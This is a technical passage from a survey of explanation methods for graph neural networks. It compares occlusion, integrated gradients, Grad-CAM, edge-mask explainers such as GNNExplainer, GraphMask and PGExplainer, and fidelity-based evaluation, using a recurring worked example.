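Integrated gradients requires a run and a backward pass at every point on the path. With 50 points, this takes as much computation as 100 to 150 runs, more than the 31 runs that occlusion needs for a 30-atom molecule. On larger graphs, integrated gradients takes less computation than occlusion, at least for graph-level predictions. Sahoo and Mishra used 50 points to explain predictions for 70 nodes of Cora, a citation network with 2,708 nodes. This took about 28 seconds on one processor core, or 0.4 seconds per explained node.

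Unlike occlusion, gradient methods also require access to the network's internal calculations.

### The baseline on a graph

The baseline in integrated gradients serves the same role as the masking value in occlusion, and changing it can alter the scores just as much. If the baseline in the capped example is the graph mean of 2, the sum starts at 14 and ends at 13. The sum stays above the cap along the whole path, so all three nodes score zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates each score into the feature's distance from the baseline and the average gradient along the path. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore scores zero, as it does under occlusion.

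The path also creates off-distribution inputs. Halfway between zero and the real input, every atom's one-hot vector is halved, so a carbon is encoded as 0.5 instead of 1. Single-node occlusion leaves all atoms except the occluded one unchanged.

In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such inputs by replacing the straight line with a route through the graph. Their method starts at one of the nodes furthest from the node being explained and follows the shortest paths between them. At each step it multiplies the difference between two neighbouring nodes' features by the gradient. Every point on the path is the feature vector of a real node. If several nodes are equally far away, the method chooses among them with a formula based on how well connected the paths are. Because it adds up the results from all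 the shortest paths, its scores no longer sum to a single difference in output.

They compared this method with ordinary integrated gradients on a three-layer GCN, using three other base points for the ordinary version: zero, a random draw from the range of each feature, and the real input plus Gaussian noise. In four synthetic datasets, each built around a known motif, they zeroed the features of the highest-scoring nodes and measured how much the prediction fell. They also measured the overlap between these nodes and the motif, where 1 is a perfect match.

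| Base point | Fall in prediction | Overlap with the motif |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.18 to −0.04 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Uniform random values | −0.06 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Input plus Gaussian noise | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Distant node, through the graph | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The route through the graph did best on both measures, but its overlap with the motif was still low. Gaussian noise probably did poorly because random numbers determine much of each score. If the base point is the input plus noise, then $x - b$ is the noise with its sign reversed.

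The negative results for zero are harder to explain, because masking the supposedly important nodes made the prediction stronger even though the scores and the test both used zero as their comparison. By contrast, in Janisiów and colleagues' experiment on molecules, integrated gradients ranked first when the test masked atoms with zeros. Simpson and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and selected the nodes above 0.8. If the rescaling ignored signs, some of the selected nodes may have lowered the prediction.

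The graph route had the largest effect on two of three citation networks, and Gaussian noise had the largest effect on the third. The falls were all below 0.02. The graph route also selected more nodes, about 18% to 22% of each graph compared with 7% to 13% for Gaussian noise, so masking them could have had a larger effect for that reason alone.

### Grad-CAM and readout masking

Grad-CAM uses the node vectors from the last layer instead of the input features. It averages the output's derivatives over all $N$ nodes to get one weight for each position $k$ in those vectors, and then scores each node by its weighted vector:

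$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{u,k}}, \qquad \text{GC}(v) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, h_{v,k}$$

The usual version finally sets negative scores to zero. Before that step, Grad-CAM is identical to readout masking if the readout is a sum and the output is linear. Such a network has the output

$$f = c + \sum_k w_k \sum_u h_{u,k}$$

The derivative with respect to $h_{u,k}$ is $w_k$ for every node $u$, so the average $\alpha_k$ is also $w_k$. Node $v$'s score is therefore $\sum_k w_k h_{v,k}$, and removing $v$'s vector from the sum lowers the output by the same amount.

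In the worked example, $w = 1$ and the final vectors are 3, 6 and 4, so both methods give A, B and C scores of 3, 6 and 4. They rank B first, although feature masking ranks it last. Of B's 6 units, 5 came from A and C. Grad-CAM therefore has the same limitation as readout masking, because it shows where information ended up after message passing, not where it started. If a Grad-CAM map and node occlusion rank the nodes differently, neither is necessarily wrong.

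If the readout takes an average, the two methods still agree if readout masking sets the masked node's vector to zero and divides by the original number of nodes, as Lin and colleagues did. They can disagree when the output is non-linear. With the cap of 8, all the derivatives are zero, so Grad-CAM scores every node zero, but removing B's vector lowers the sum to 7 and the output by 1.

Setting negative scores to zero further reduces the agreement. For example, it would make Lin and colleagues' trifluoromethyl groups look irrelevant, even though they lower the predicted solubility.

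Analysts can also apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, but averaging the derivatives hides differences in the nodes' positions. In the two-layer version of the example, the vectors after the first layer are 3, 6 and 4, and the output's derivatives with respect to them are 2, 3 and 2. Multiplying each vector by its own derivative gives 6, 18 and 8, which add up to the output of 32. Grad-CAM multiplies each vector by the average derivative, 7/3, and gives 7, 14 and 9.33.

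### The first adaptations to graphs

Several groups adapted gradient methods from images to graphs in 2019. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour tested squared-gradient saliency, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass), and layerwise relevance propagation. Relevance propagation gave the most natural explanation of their infection task. On a second task, predicting how well molecules dissolve in water, it gave hydroxyl groups positive scores and non-polar aromatic rings negative ones, which matches their known effects on solubility.

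They also identified two problems specific to graphs. If edges have no features, or identical ones, gradients with respect to the input cannot assign any importance to a connection. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggested combining explanations from several steps of message passing to show the route. The other problem is maximum pooling, which can pass the gradient to only one of its inputs. If two sick neighbours could each explain an infection, the explanation may include only one of them. Occlusion has the opposite weakness here, scoring both neighbours zero because they are redundant.

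*Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method* (2019) extended gradient attribution from a node's own features to those of its neighbours. Pope and colleagues adapted saliency, Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation, which passes probabilities back through the network's positive weights, to graph networks. They trained three-layer networks on three sets of molecules and two sets of scene graphs, whose nodes are objects in a photograph. They compared the methods by how much accuracy fell when they occluded every node scoring above 0.01, and by how much the maps for the two classes differed.

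Occluding the nodes that saliency marked caused the largest fall in accuracy on four of the five datasets and tied for the largest on the fifth. On Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, the fall was 0.53, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM. But on the molecules, the saliency maps marked more than 99% of the atoms, and nearly the same atoms for both classes. Occluding them removed almost the whole molecule, so the large fall is weak evidence that saliency ranks atoms well.

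The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes shared almost no nodes, which Pope and colleagues considered a major advantage. The method itself may cause part of this separation. Training a two-class network tends to push the weights for the two classes in opposite directions, so a node with a positive score for one class will often have a negative score for the other. Clipping negative scores then removes the node from the other class's map.

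A companion paper, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), used such maps to look for the groups of atoms responsible for a chemical property. The structures Grad-CAM marked most often included amides, sulfonamides and aromatic rings, though the researchers noted that only experiments could confirm their role. They also tried averaging the Grad-CAM maps from all layers, a variant that *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) adopted to obtain smoother scores.

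### Gradients on edges

Feature gradients cannot score an edge directly, so researchers also give each edge a weight of 1 and take the derivative with respect to that weight. Occluding an edge means setting its weight to zero. He et al. proved that the derivative and occlusion give the same score in a linear GNN that sums its messages, if each layer has its own copy of the edge.

The proof divides the output into paths. Each path starts at a node's input features, crosses one edge per layer and ends at the prediction. Its contribution is the starting feature multiplied by the weights and edge factors along the path, and in a linear network the output is the sum of these contributions. A path crosses exactly one edge in any given layer, so the output depends linearly on each edge weight in that layer. The derivative with respect to an edge weight therefore equals the total contribution of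 the paths that use that edge. Removing the edge from that layer subtracts the same amount from the output.

The result does not extend to removing an edge from every layer at once, because a path can cross the same connection more than once. In the two-layer version of the worked example, giving the A–B edge a weight $\omega$ in both layers changes the output to

$$f(\omega) = 18 + 11\omega + 3\omega^2$$

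At $\omega = 1$ the output is 32 and the derivative is 17, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 14. Removing it from the first layer alone lowers the output by 8, and removing it from the second layer alone lowers it by 9. These decreases match the two layerwise derivatives. Their sum is 17 rather than 14 because it counts twice the 3 units from information that crosses from A to B and back, or from B to A and back.

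For networks with ReLU units, He and colleagues assume that every unit is active with the same probability, independently of the others. On average, each layer's derivative is then a constant multiple of the derivative in a linear network with the same weights, so the network behaves linearly in expectation. Real units violate this assumption because whether they are active depends on the input and can change when an edge disappears. The result therefore makes it plausible that gradients and occlusion agree for a trained network, but doesn't guarantee that they agree for any single prediction.

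He and colleagues tested it on GCN, attention-based and summing networks with one to five layers, using five node-classification datasets and three graph-classification datasets. They compared the edge scores by cosine similarity and concluded that layerwise gradients approximate layerwise occlusion in practice. The similarity was also very high in every layer of a four-layer network trained on a version of the infection task.

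For edges weighted equally in all layers, they recorded whether the derivative changed sign as the weight fell from 1 to 0. Few derivatives did in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. For graph-level predictions, the derivative at the real input may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing an edge. The averages and layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's values) in their graph classifiers may have contributed to the sign changes.

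The gradient also depends on where the edge weight enters the calculation. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients for both of the edge rankings they compared. They applied the weight before the network computed its neighbour counts or attention for one ranking, and to the finished message for the other. In the GCN example, A's vector is about 1.41 when the A–B edge has its full weight. If the weight is applied to the message, raising it from 0 to 1 moves A's vector from 1 to 1.41, so the edge scores +0.41. If the weight is applied before the neighbour counts, the same increase moves the vector from 2 to 1.41, so the edge scores −0.59. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, each ranking produced the larger change in output when the test removed edges at the same point in the calculation where that ranking had applied the weight.

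Edge gradients are also closely related to learned edge masks: He and colleagues found that their signs often predict which edges GNNExplainer keeps.

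## Explainers that learn masks over edges and nodes

GNNExplainer learns an edge mask, a weight between 0 and 1 on each edge that scales the messages sent along it. Unlike occlusion, which tests one part of the graph at a time, it adjusts all the weights together to find a small part of the graph that still gives the original prediction. Several later explainers also use masks but find them in different ways.

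### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

The method explains one prediction at a time and never changes the trained network.

1. It takes the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For a node-level prediction this is the receptive field.
2. It gives each edge $e$ a free number $M_e$ and converts it to a weight $\omega_e = 1/(1 + e^{-M_e})$, which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. It runs the network with these weights on the edges and computes a loss.
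4. It changes each $M_e$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then returns to step 3. The experiments in *GNNExplainer* used 100 to 300 rounds.
5. It discards the edges with low weights. The remaining edges are the explanation.

In common implementations, the loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid \omega) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e - \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_e \bigl[\omega_e \log \omega_e + (1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\bigr]$$

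The first term is small if the model still assigns the predicted class $y$ a high probability on the masked graph. The second is a size penalty that adds $\alpha$ for every edge kept at full weight. The third is an entropy penalty, which is largest when a weight is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it discourages weights in between.

*GNNExplainer* derives the first term from mutual information, the amount by which knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the label. A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method replaces the choice of a subgraph with continuous weights. The derivation assumes a convex objective, which neural networks do not have, so the paper relies on experiments to show that the method still finds good explanations.

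GNNExplainer can also learn a feature mask, with one weight for each position in the feature vectors. All nodes share these weights, so the mask might show that charge matters in a molecule but not which atom's charge. GNNExplainer replaces masked features with values sampled from the data instead of zeros, because a feature can be important even when its value is close to zero.

In the worked example, scaling both directions of each edge gives an output of $6 + 3\omega_{AB} + 4\omega_{BC}$. Suppose the network converts this output into a probability of "active" by subtracting 8 and applying the function from step 2. The table gives the loss for each set of edges with $\alpha = 0.2$. The entropy penalty is zero in every row because each weight is 0 or 1.

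| Edges kept | Output | Probability | First term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 13 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.407 |
| B–C only | 10 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| A–B only | 9 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.513 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 2.127 |

Keeping only B–C has the lowest loss. If $\alpha$ were below 0.12, keeping both edges would have the lowest loss, so the explanation depends on $\alpha$ as well as the network. Without the entropy penalty, the best mask would give B–C a weight of 1 and A–B a weight of about 0.21, which does not correspond to any actual subgraph.

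The analyst must also choose a final cut-off, which sets the size of the explanation. In its experiments, *GNNExplainer* set this size to that of the planted pattern for synthetic graphs and to 10 for real graphs. An analyst who doesn't know the pattern in advance has to guess the size.

Running GNNExplainer for 100 to 300 rounds takes about as much computation as 200 to 900 runs of the network, while node occlusion of a 30-atom molecule takes 31 runs.

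### What is lost and what suffices

Occlusion measures how much the prediction drops when one part of the graph is removed, whereas GNNExplainer searches for a small part that is enough to preserve the prediction. Their results can differ when parts of the graph are redundant. With the output capped at 8, removing A–B lowers the sum from 13 to 10 and removing B–C instead lowers it to 9, so the output stays at 8 both times and both edges have an occlusion score of zero. A mask that keeps only one of these edges also preserves the output. Both results are correct, since neither edge is necessary and either one is sufficient, but the edge the mask drops is just as useful as the one it keeps.

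If the network instead returns only the part of the sum above 10, the output is 3, and removing either edge lowers it to zero. Both edges are then necessary, so a mask has to keep both to preserve the prediction.

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, tested what happens when a prediction depends on many edges. Each of their graphs had 6 to 12 outer nodes joined to a central one by coloured edges, and a network was trained to predict whether edges of one colour outnumbered those of another. The trained network was always right, which required counting all the edges of both colours, so a faithful explanation should include all of them.

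On a task that asks whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of a second, every edge that GNNExplainer selected was relevant, but it found only 16.8% of the relevant edges. If the first colour is more common, one edge of that colour is enough to preserve the answer. Otherwise, an empty graph gives the same answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias, because the search starts from a known prediction and finds a smaller graph that reproduces it. A search for the smallest sufficient set of edges, which didn't use learned weights, found 16.7% of the relevant edges, so the problem comes from looking for the smallest sufficient set rather than from the optimisation.

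Edge occlusion might do better on this task. If the network's score were the difference between the two counts, each edge of the first colour would get an attribution of +1, each edge of the second −1 and all others 0. A trained network's score may be less regular.

### GraphMask and PGExplainer

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed GraphMask to avoid hindsight bias. A small network, trained on many graphs, selects which messages to keep in each layer. Its inputs for each message are the message itself and the current vectors of the two nodes it passes between, so it has no access to later layers or the prediction. Training minimises the number of messages kept while holding the change in output within a set tolerance.

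GraphMask allows weights of exactly zero, because even a small positive weight lets some information through. It replaces each dropped message with a learned vector, so the number of messages a node receives stays the same. It can therefore treat an edge as superfluous if the edge matters only because it changes a neighbour count.

GraphMask found all the relevant coloured edges, and 98.8% of the edges it selected were relevant. When the researchers optimised its weights separately for each graph, it found only 26.2% of the relevant edges. Training across graphs therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

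In a three-layer network that answers questions by combining several documents, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges and changed accuracy by only 0.4%. About 52% of the edges it kept were in the bottom layer, where GNNExplainer placed only 4.3% of its total weight. Removing the bottom layer's messages for all questions lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. This supports GraphMask's greater emphasis on the bottom layer, although the test measures the accuracy lost when messages are removed, while GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction.

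*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which also trains a small network to predict edge weights. This network takes the final vectors of the two nodes that an edge joins and, for a node-level prediction, the final vector of the target node. Unlike GraphMask, PGExplainer therefore uses vectors computed after message passing, and it produces one mask for the whole graph instead of one per layer.

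During training, PGExplainer treats each weight as a probability, samples masks that are close to 0 or 1, and adjusts the small network so that the masked graphs preserve the original predictions. Once trained, it can explain a new graph without further optimisation. Luo and colleagues found it to be up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer.

Luo and colleagues also argue that training across graphs helps PGExplainer ignore patterns common to all classes. For one mutagenic molecule, PGExplainer selected both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer selected the carbon rings and part of one nitro group. Luo and colleagues count the rings as a mistake because non-mutagenic molecules contain them too. The *GNNExplainer* paper counts a carbon ring as a correct finding on the same dataset. A ring could help preserve a particular prediction without distinguishing the two classes, so the disagreement is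 partly about what an explanation should contain.

### PGM-Explainer

Vu and Thai (2020) point out in *PGM-Explainer* that GNNExplainer needs a network that accepts fractional edges, which most software libraries did not support at the time. Their method, like occlusion, only needs to run the network. It masks randomly chosen nodes by replacing their features with the average over all nodes, and records which nodes it masked and whether the prediction changed significantly. After many runs, it uses statistical tests to discard nodes that appear unrelated to the prediction. It then fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with a probability for each combination.

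Of these explainers, this is the closest to node occlusion, but it masks many nodes at once and can therefore detect redundancy. In the capped example, masking A or B alone with zero has no effect. If each node has a 50% chance of being masked, the output changes in 3/4 of the runs in which A is masked and 1/2 of those in which it is not, and likewise for B. A Bayesian network can also record that masking A matters only if B or C is masked too.

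However, recording only whether the prediction changed discards the size of the effect, and can miss the effect entirely. For example, suppose the uncapped network labels a graph "active" when its output exceeds 8, and only a change of label counts as significant. Masking any combination of nodes with the graph mean of 2 leaves the output at 11 or more, so the label never changes and PGM-Explainer gets no information about which nodes matter.

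### Following the sign of edge gradients

GNNExplainer also loses information about the size of an edge's effect, and He and colleagues worked out why. In a two-class task, the loss falls as the score of the predicted class rises. An edge's best weight is therefore 1 if increasing the weight raises that score at every value from 0 to 1, and 0 if it lowers the score at every value. They proved this for one edge at a time, ignoring the penalties. For a network with a single linear layer, the best mask keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively to the score.

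The strength of an edge's effect therefore influences how fast its weight changes but not the weight's final value. In the worked example, the edges contribute 3 and 4 to the output, but without a size penalty both weights move towards 1. Occlusion preserves the difference between the two contributions.

The penalties change this only slightly. The size penalty pushes all weights equally towards zero, which removes edges whose gradient is close to zero. The entropy penalty has no effect at 0.5, the average starting weight, and then speeds up whatever movement the first steps began.

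He and colleagues tested the prediction on graphs with 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 grey ones. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that gives an edge a weight of 1 if its gradient is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998. They had chosen a task and settings that matched the theory, with no entropy penalty. The similarity was 0.847 with default settings on the infection task, which needed four non-linear layers.

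The same experiment shows that GNNExplainer cannot identify negative evidence. If the network predicts "more red", an edge to a blue neighbour counts against the prediction and an edge to a grey one is irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gives both a weight near zero. In a linear network like this one, occlusion gives the blue edge a negative score and the grey edge a score of about zero.

Running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target solves this for two classes, because the second mask keeps the blue edges. When He and colleagues subtracted the second mask from the first, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the original gradients. With three colours, there are two other classes, so the analyst has to choose which one to target. In their three-colour version, the gradients no longer marked the other colours as negative evidence, because the network could score each class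 separately.

The theory is weakest for graph-level predictions because almost all of their edge gradients change sign as an edge's weight falls from 1 to 0. He and colleagues suggest that the penalties, which push the weights towards 0 or 1, may explain why the masks still resembled the positive-gradient rule. Their proofs also treat edges separately, while GNNExplainer changes all the weights at once and can miss or create dependencies between them.

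### Turning edge scores into node scores

To compare an edge mask with node occlusion, an analyst has to convert edge scores into node scores. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes how many explainers include every node that touches a selected edge. In the worked example, selecting edge B–C includes B and C without ranking them.

To rank the nodes, the analyst can sum or average the scores of each node's edges. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives each directed edge's score to the node that sends the message, on the assumption that an important message makes its sender important. In the worked example, removing A–B lowers the output by 3, of which 2 comes from A's message to B and 1 from B's message to A. Removing B–C lowers it by 4, of which 3 comes from C's message to B and 1 from B's message to C.

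| Node score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the node's edges | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Average over the node's edges | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Sum over messages sent | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Node occlusion with zero | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Summing each node's edge scores ranks B first, while node occlusion ranks it last. Edge effects are additive in this network, so the sums equal the isolation scores and measure the effect of a node's connections rather than of its features.

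Scores based on the messages each node sends come closer to occlusion. They omit only what each node contributes to its own vector, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Adding these amounts gives the occlusion scores of 4, 3 and 6. This works only for a single linear layer. In later layers, nodes also pass on what they received, so an important message doesn't necessarily mean that the sender's own features matter.

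Learned weights make the conversion even less informative. If GNNExplainer gives both edges a weight of 1, the sums for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 1, which are just the number of edges each node has. In a larger graph, a node with ten edges of weight 0.2 would outrank a node with one edge of weight 1.

Converting node scores to edge scores also loses information. Luo and colleagues did this for a gradient method by averaging the scores of each edge's two nodes. Averaging the occlusion scores in the same way gives 3.5 for A–B and 4.5 for B–C, and the original node scores cannot be recovered from those two numbers.

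Learning a mask over nodes removes the need to convert edge scores into node scores. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* uses a version of GNNExplainer that learns one weight per node. If each weight scales its node's features, this is a learned form of feature masking, but the aim is still to find a set of nodes sufficient for the prediction.

### Variation between runs

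Explainers that start from random weights can give different explanations for the same prediction. This could happen even with a perfect search. In the capped example, either edge A–B or edge B–C alone preserves the output, so the starting weights may determine which one the explainer keeps.

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) found that GNNExplainer's feature weights changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the random seed, even though all the networks reached 100% accuracy. The networks were trained to distinguish two kinds of random graph, one in which edges are placed at random and one in which a few nodes have far more edges than the rest. Each node had four features: its number of neighbours, its neighbours' average number of neighbours, how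 densely its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number, a measure of how deeply it sits in a well-connected part of the graph.

The two kinds of graph differ mainly in the number of neighbours, but GNNExplainer often did not rank this feature as the most important. It consistently gave a low weight to the density of connections among neighbours, which is low in both kinds, in comparisons of these graphs. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that analysts should use GNNExplainer's feature weights with caution.

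Their results do not isolate variation in the explainer, because each new seed also produced a new trained network. Two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different features, especially when the features overlap as much as these do. Their explanations should then differ, and their occlusion scores probably would too. For the same reason, an unexpected feature ranking does not prove an explanation wrong.

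An analyst can measure how much the explainer itself varies by keeping the network fixed and repeating only the explanation with different seeds. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared GraphMask's decisions across five seeds using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for the question-answering network, and 0.74 and 0.79 for two networks that identify the roles of words in a sentence.

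Node occlusion with a fixed masking value gives the same scores on every run, apart from rounding. Occlusion with sampled values varies between runs, but averaging over more samples reduces the variation. Averaging learned masks is less straightforward. If half the runs keep A–B and half keep B–C, the average gives both edges 0.5 and doesn't show that either edge alone is enough.

### Learning to predict removal effects

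Explaining every node in a large graph with GNNExplainer takes a lot of computation because each target node needs a separate optimisation. In *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) explain that it cannot simply process many targets together, because if two targets share a neighbour, their gradients add up there and the separate scores are lost. They instead divide the graph into clusters, copy into each cluster the neighbours that the division cut off, and explain one node from each cluster at the same time.

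Occlusion can avoid this mixing if the analyst records each target's prediction separately. Masking one node and running the network on the whole graph gives that node's effect on every other node's prediction. The 2,708 nodes of Cora therefore need 2,709 runs, including one with nothing masked, compared with 2,708 optimisations of 100 or more rounds each. But on a graph with millions of nodes, even one run per node may be too many.

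Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution*, reduce the cost by training a second network to predict the effects of removal. Their method, LARA, does not predict single-node occlusion. Its target for node $j$ is an average over all sets $S$ that contain $j$:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \ni j} \bigl[ f(G_S) - f(G_{N \setminus S}) \bigr]$$

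Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ nodes that can affect the prediction, and $G_S$ is the graph with only the nodes in $S$ and the edges between them. Rearranging the sum shows that $\phi_j$ is the average change in output from adding $j$ to each possible set of the other nodes. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. It resembles the Shapley value but gives every set equal weight.

In the uncapped example, LARA's targets for A, B and C are 3.5, 4.5 and 5, while deleting one node at a time gives 5, 8 and 7. Deleting single nodes ranks B first, but LARA's target ranks C first because B's contribution depends on its neighbours being present, and many of the sets leave them out.

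LARA's network computes two vectors for each node, one for its role as a source of influence and one for its role as a target. The predicted effect of node $j$ on node $i$ is the dot product of $j$'s source vector and $i$'s target vector. Separate vectors allow $j$ to affect $i$ more than $i$ affects $j$. During training, LARA samples random sets of nodes, keeps a running average of the measured effects and adjusts the vectors so that the predicted effects match it.

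Rong and colleagues tested LARA on a citation network with more than 160,000 nodes and a million edges. Explaining 100,000 nodes took LARA 417 seconds, compared with 3,535 for PGExplainer and 12,101 for GNNExplainer. Training LARA takes additional time, so the saving depends on how many predictions need explaining.

The drawback is that each score is a prediction about the network instead of a measurement. Errors can come from the limited number of sampled sets and from the second network's failure to fit them. Rong and colleagues assessed LARA by fidelity, which measures how much the output changes after removing the nodes selected by an explanation or keeping only those nodes. A good result means that the selected nodes matter as a group, but individual scores could still be wrong.

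The same approach could predict ordinary node occlusion if the network were trained on single-node scores. Each score takes one extra run to compute and has no sampling error if the masking value is fixed. An analyst could then measure the true scores for a random sample of nodes and report the average error. The sample should include nodes from unusual graphs, since a network trained on typical ones may predict their scores poorly. For any prediction with serious consequences, the analyst can still run the occlusion directly.

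## Testing explanations against the model's own behaviour

Fidelity is the most common check on an explanation when nobody knows the correct one, and Rong and colleagues used it to assess LARA. Measuring it involves removing parts of the graph and rerunning the model, as occlusion does, so it can favour occlusion's explanations for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### Fidelity and sparsity

The usual definitions come from the survey by Yuan and colleagues. For an explanation $S$, which is a set of nodes or edges in a graph $G$, they are

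$$\text{Fid}_+(S) = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_-(S) = f(G) - f(S), \qquad \text{Sparsity}(S) = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

Here $f(G \setminus S)$ is the output after removing the explanation, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the explanation remains. A good explanation has high fidelity+, fidelity− close to zero and high sparsity. Evaluators average each measure over many predictions.

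In the uncapped worked example, masking with zeros gives the explanation {C} a fidelity+ of 6, a fidelity− of 7 and a sparsity of 2/3. The explanation {A, C} has a fidelity+ of 10, a fidelity− of 3 and a sparsity of 1/3. The whole graph gets the best possible fidelity scores, 13 and 0, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

Some papers measure the change in the predicted probability, while others record only whether the predicted class changes. Evaluators can also use either the predicted class or the true class. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses the predicted class for explaining the model and the true class for explaining the phenomenon behind the data. With the true class, an explanation of a wrong prediction can score zero even if removing it changes the prediction, because the model may switch from one wrong class to another.

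### Why occlusion wins a single-node test

If the explanation is a single node $v$, and the test uses the same removal operation and masking value as occlusion, then fidelity+ is the occlusion score:

$$\text{Fid}_+(\{v\}) = f(X) - f(X_{v \leftarrow b}) = \text{Occ}(v)$$

No single node has a higher fidelity+ than the one occlusion ranks first, but this shows only that occlusion and fidelity+ use the same subtraction. In a linear network, occlusion's advantage extends to explanations of any size and to fidelity−, because the effects of masking several nodes add up.

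In non-linear networks, occlusion can lose its advantage once the explanation contains more than one node. With the output capped at 8, the occlusion scores of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1. The best pair is A and C, with a fidelity+ of 5, compared with 4 for B and C. Occlusion ranks C first but leaves A and B tied. Integrated gradients ranks A above B and finds the best pair.

The identity also fails if the test removes nodes in a different way. Occlusion with zeros ranks C first in the uncapped network, but if the test isolates nodes instead, B's fidelity+ is 7 and C's is 4. Changing the masking value can have the same effect. If the test masks with the graph mean and ignores the sign of the change, B scores 3 and C scores 2.

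Even when the test masks nodes in the same way as occlusion, occlusion can score worse than another explainer if there are more than two classes and the test counts only changes in the predicted class. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Masking one node changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and masking another changes them to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20. Occlusion ranks the first node higher because masking it lowers the predicted class's probability more, but only masking the second node changes the prediction.

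Occlusion does worst on fidelity− when a graph contains redundant parts. If a molecule has two toxic groups and either is enough for the prediction, masking one atom at a time hardly changes the output. Small effects elsewhere may then determine the ranking, and the explanation can leave out both groups. GNNExplainer has an advantage here because the main term of its loss favours masks that preserve the prediction, which is close to what fidelity− measures.

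### Occlusion in GraphFramEx

Amara and colleagues compared twelve methods, including a random baseline, on ten real node-classification datasets such as citation networks and Facebook pages. Their version of occlusion removes one edge at a time instead of masking node features. They kept the ten highest-scoring edges from each method and combined the two fidelity measures, based on changes of class, in a characterisation score:

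$$\text{Char} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}_+\,(1 - \text{Fid}_-)}{\text{Fid}_+ + (1 - \text{Fid}_-)}$$

This score is the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−, so it is low if either is low. A method with a fidelity+ of 0.6 and a fidelity− of 0.1 scores 0.72, but one with a fidelity+ of 0.1 and a fidelity− of 0 scores 0.18.

The comparison covered four settings, which combined the true or predicted class with weighted or unweighted edges. Saliency had the best average score and occlusion came second. Occlusion ranked first for the predicted class with unweighted edges. That setting is the most similar to how occlusion works, since occlusion deletes whole edges and compares the model's output before and after. Occlusion took about 10,000 times as long as saliency.

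Saliency did better on fidelity+, and occlusion did better on fidelity−. This is the opposite of what the single-node identity might suggest. A likely reason is that the test removed ten edges together. If some of those edges could compensate for the loss of others, scores from single removals would have underestimated their joint effect.

Most methods had a fidelity− close to zero, so that measure barely distinguished them. Only three methods exceeded a fidelity+ of 0.6 in any setting: saliency, occlusion and a baseline that ranks edges by their distance from the target without using the model. The baseline's success suggests that cutting a node off from its nearest neighbours is often enough to change the prediction.

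The methods ranked differently on an eBay transaction graph with 289,000 nodes, where about 1.5% of the transactions were fraudulent. GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining the frauds that the model had correctly identified. Amara and colleagues attribute this to its separate masks for edges and features, whereas saliency and integrated gradients derived their edge scores from the feature scores.

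### Retraining on the altered graphs

When removing edges changes a prediction, the cause may be the lost information, or it may be that the remaining graph is unlike those the model was trained on. *GInX-Eval* tries to separate these two causes by fine-tuning the model on the altered graphs.

1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the training and test sets.
2. The evaluator removes the top 10% of edges from each graph, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%.
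3. At each level, the evaluator continues training the original model on the reduced training graphs.
4. The GInX score is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the reduced test graphs, so a high score means that the removed edges carried information the model could not replace.

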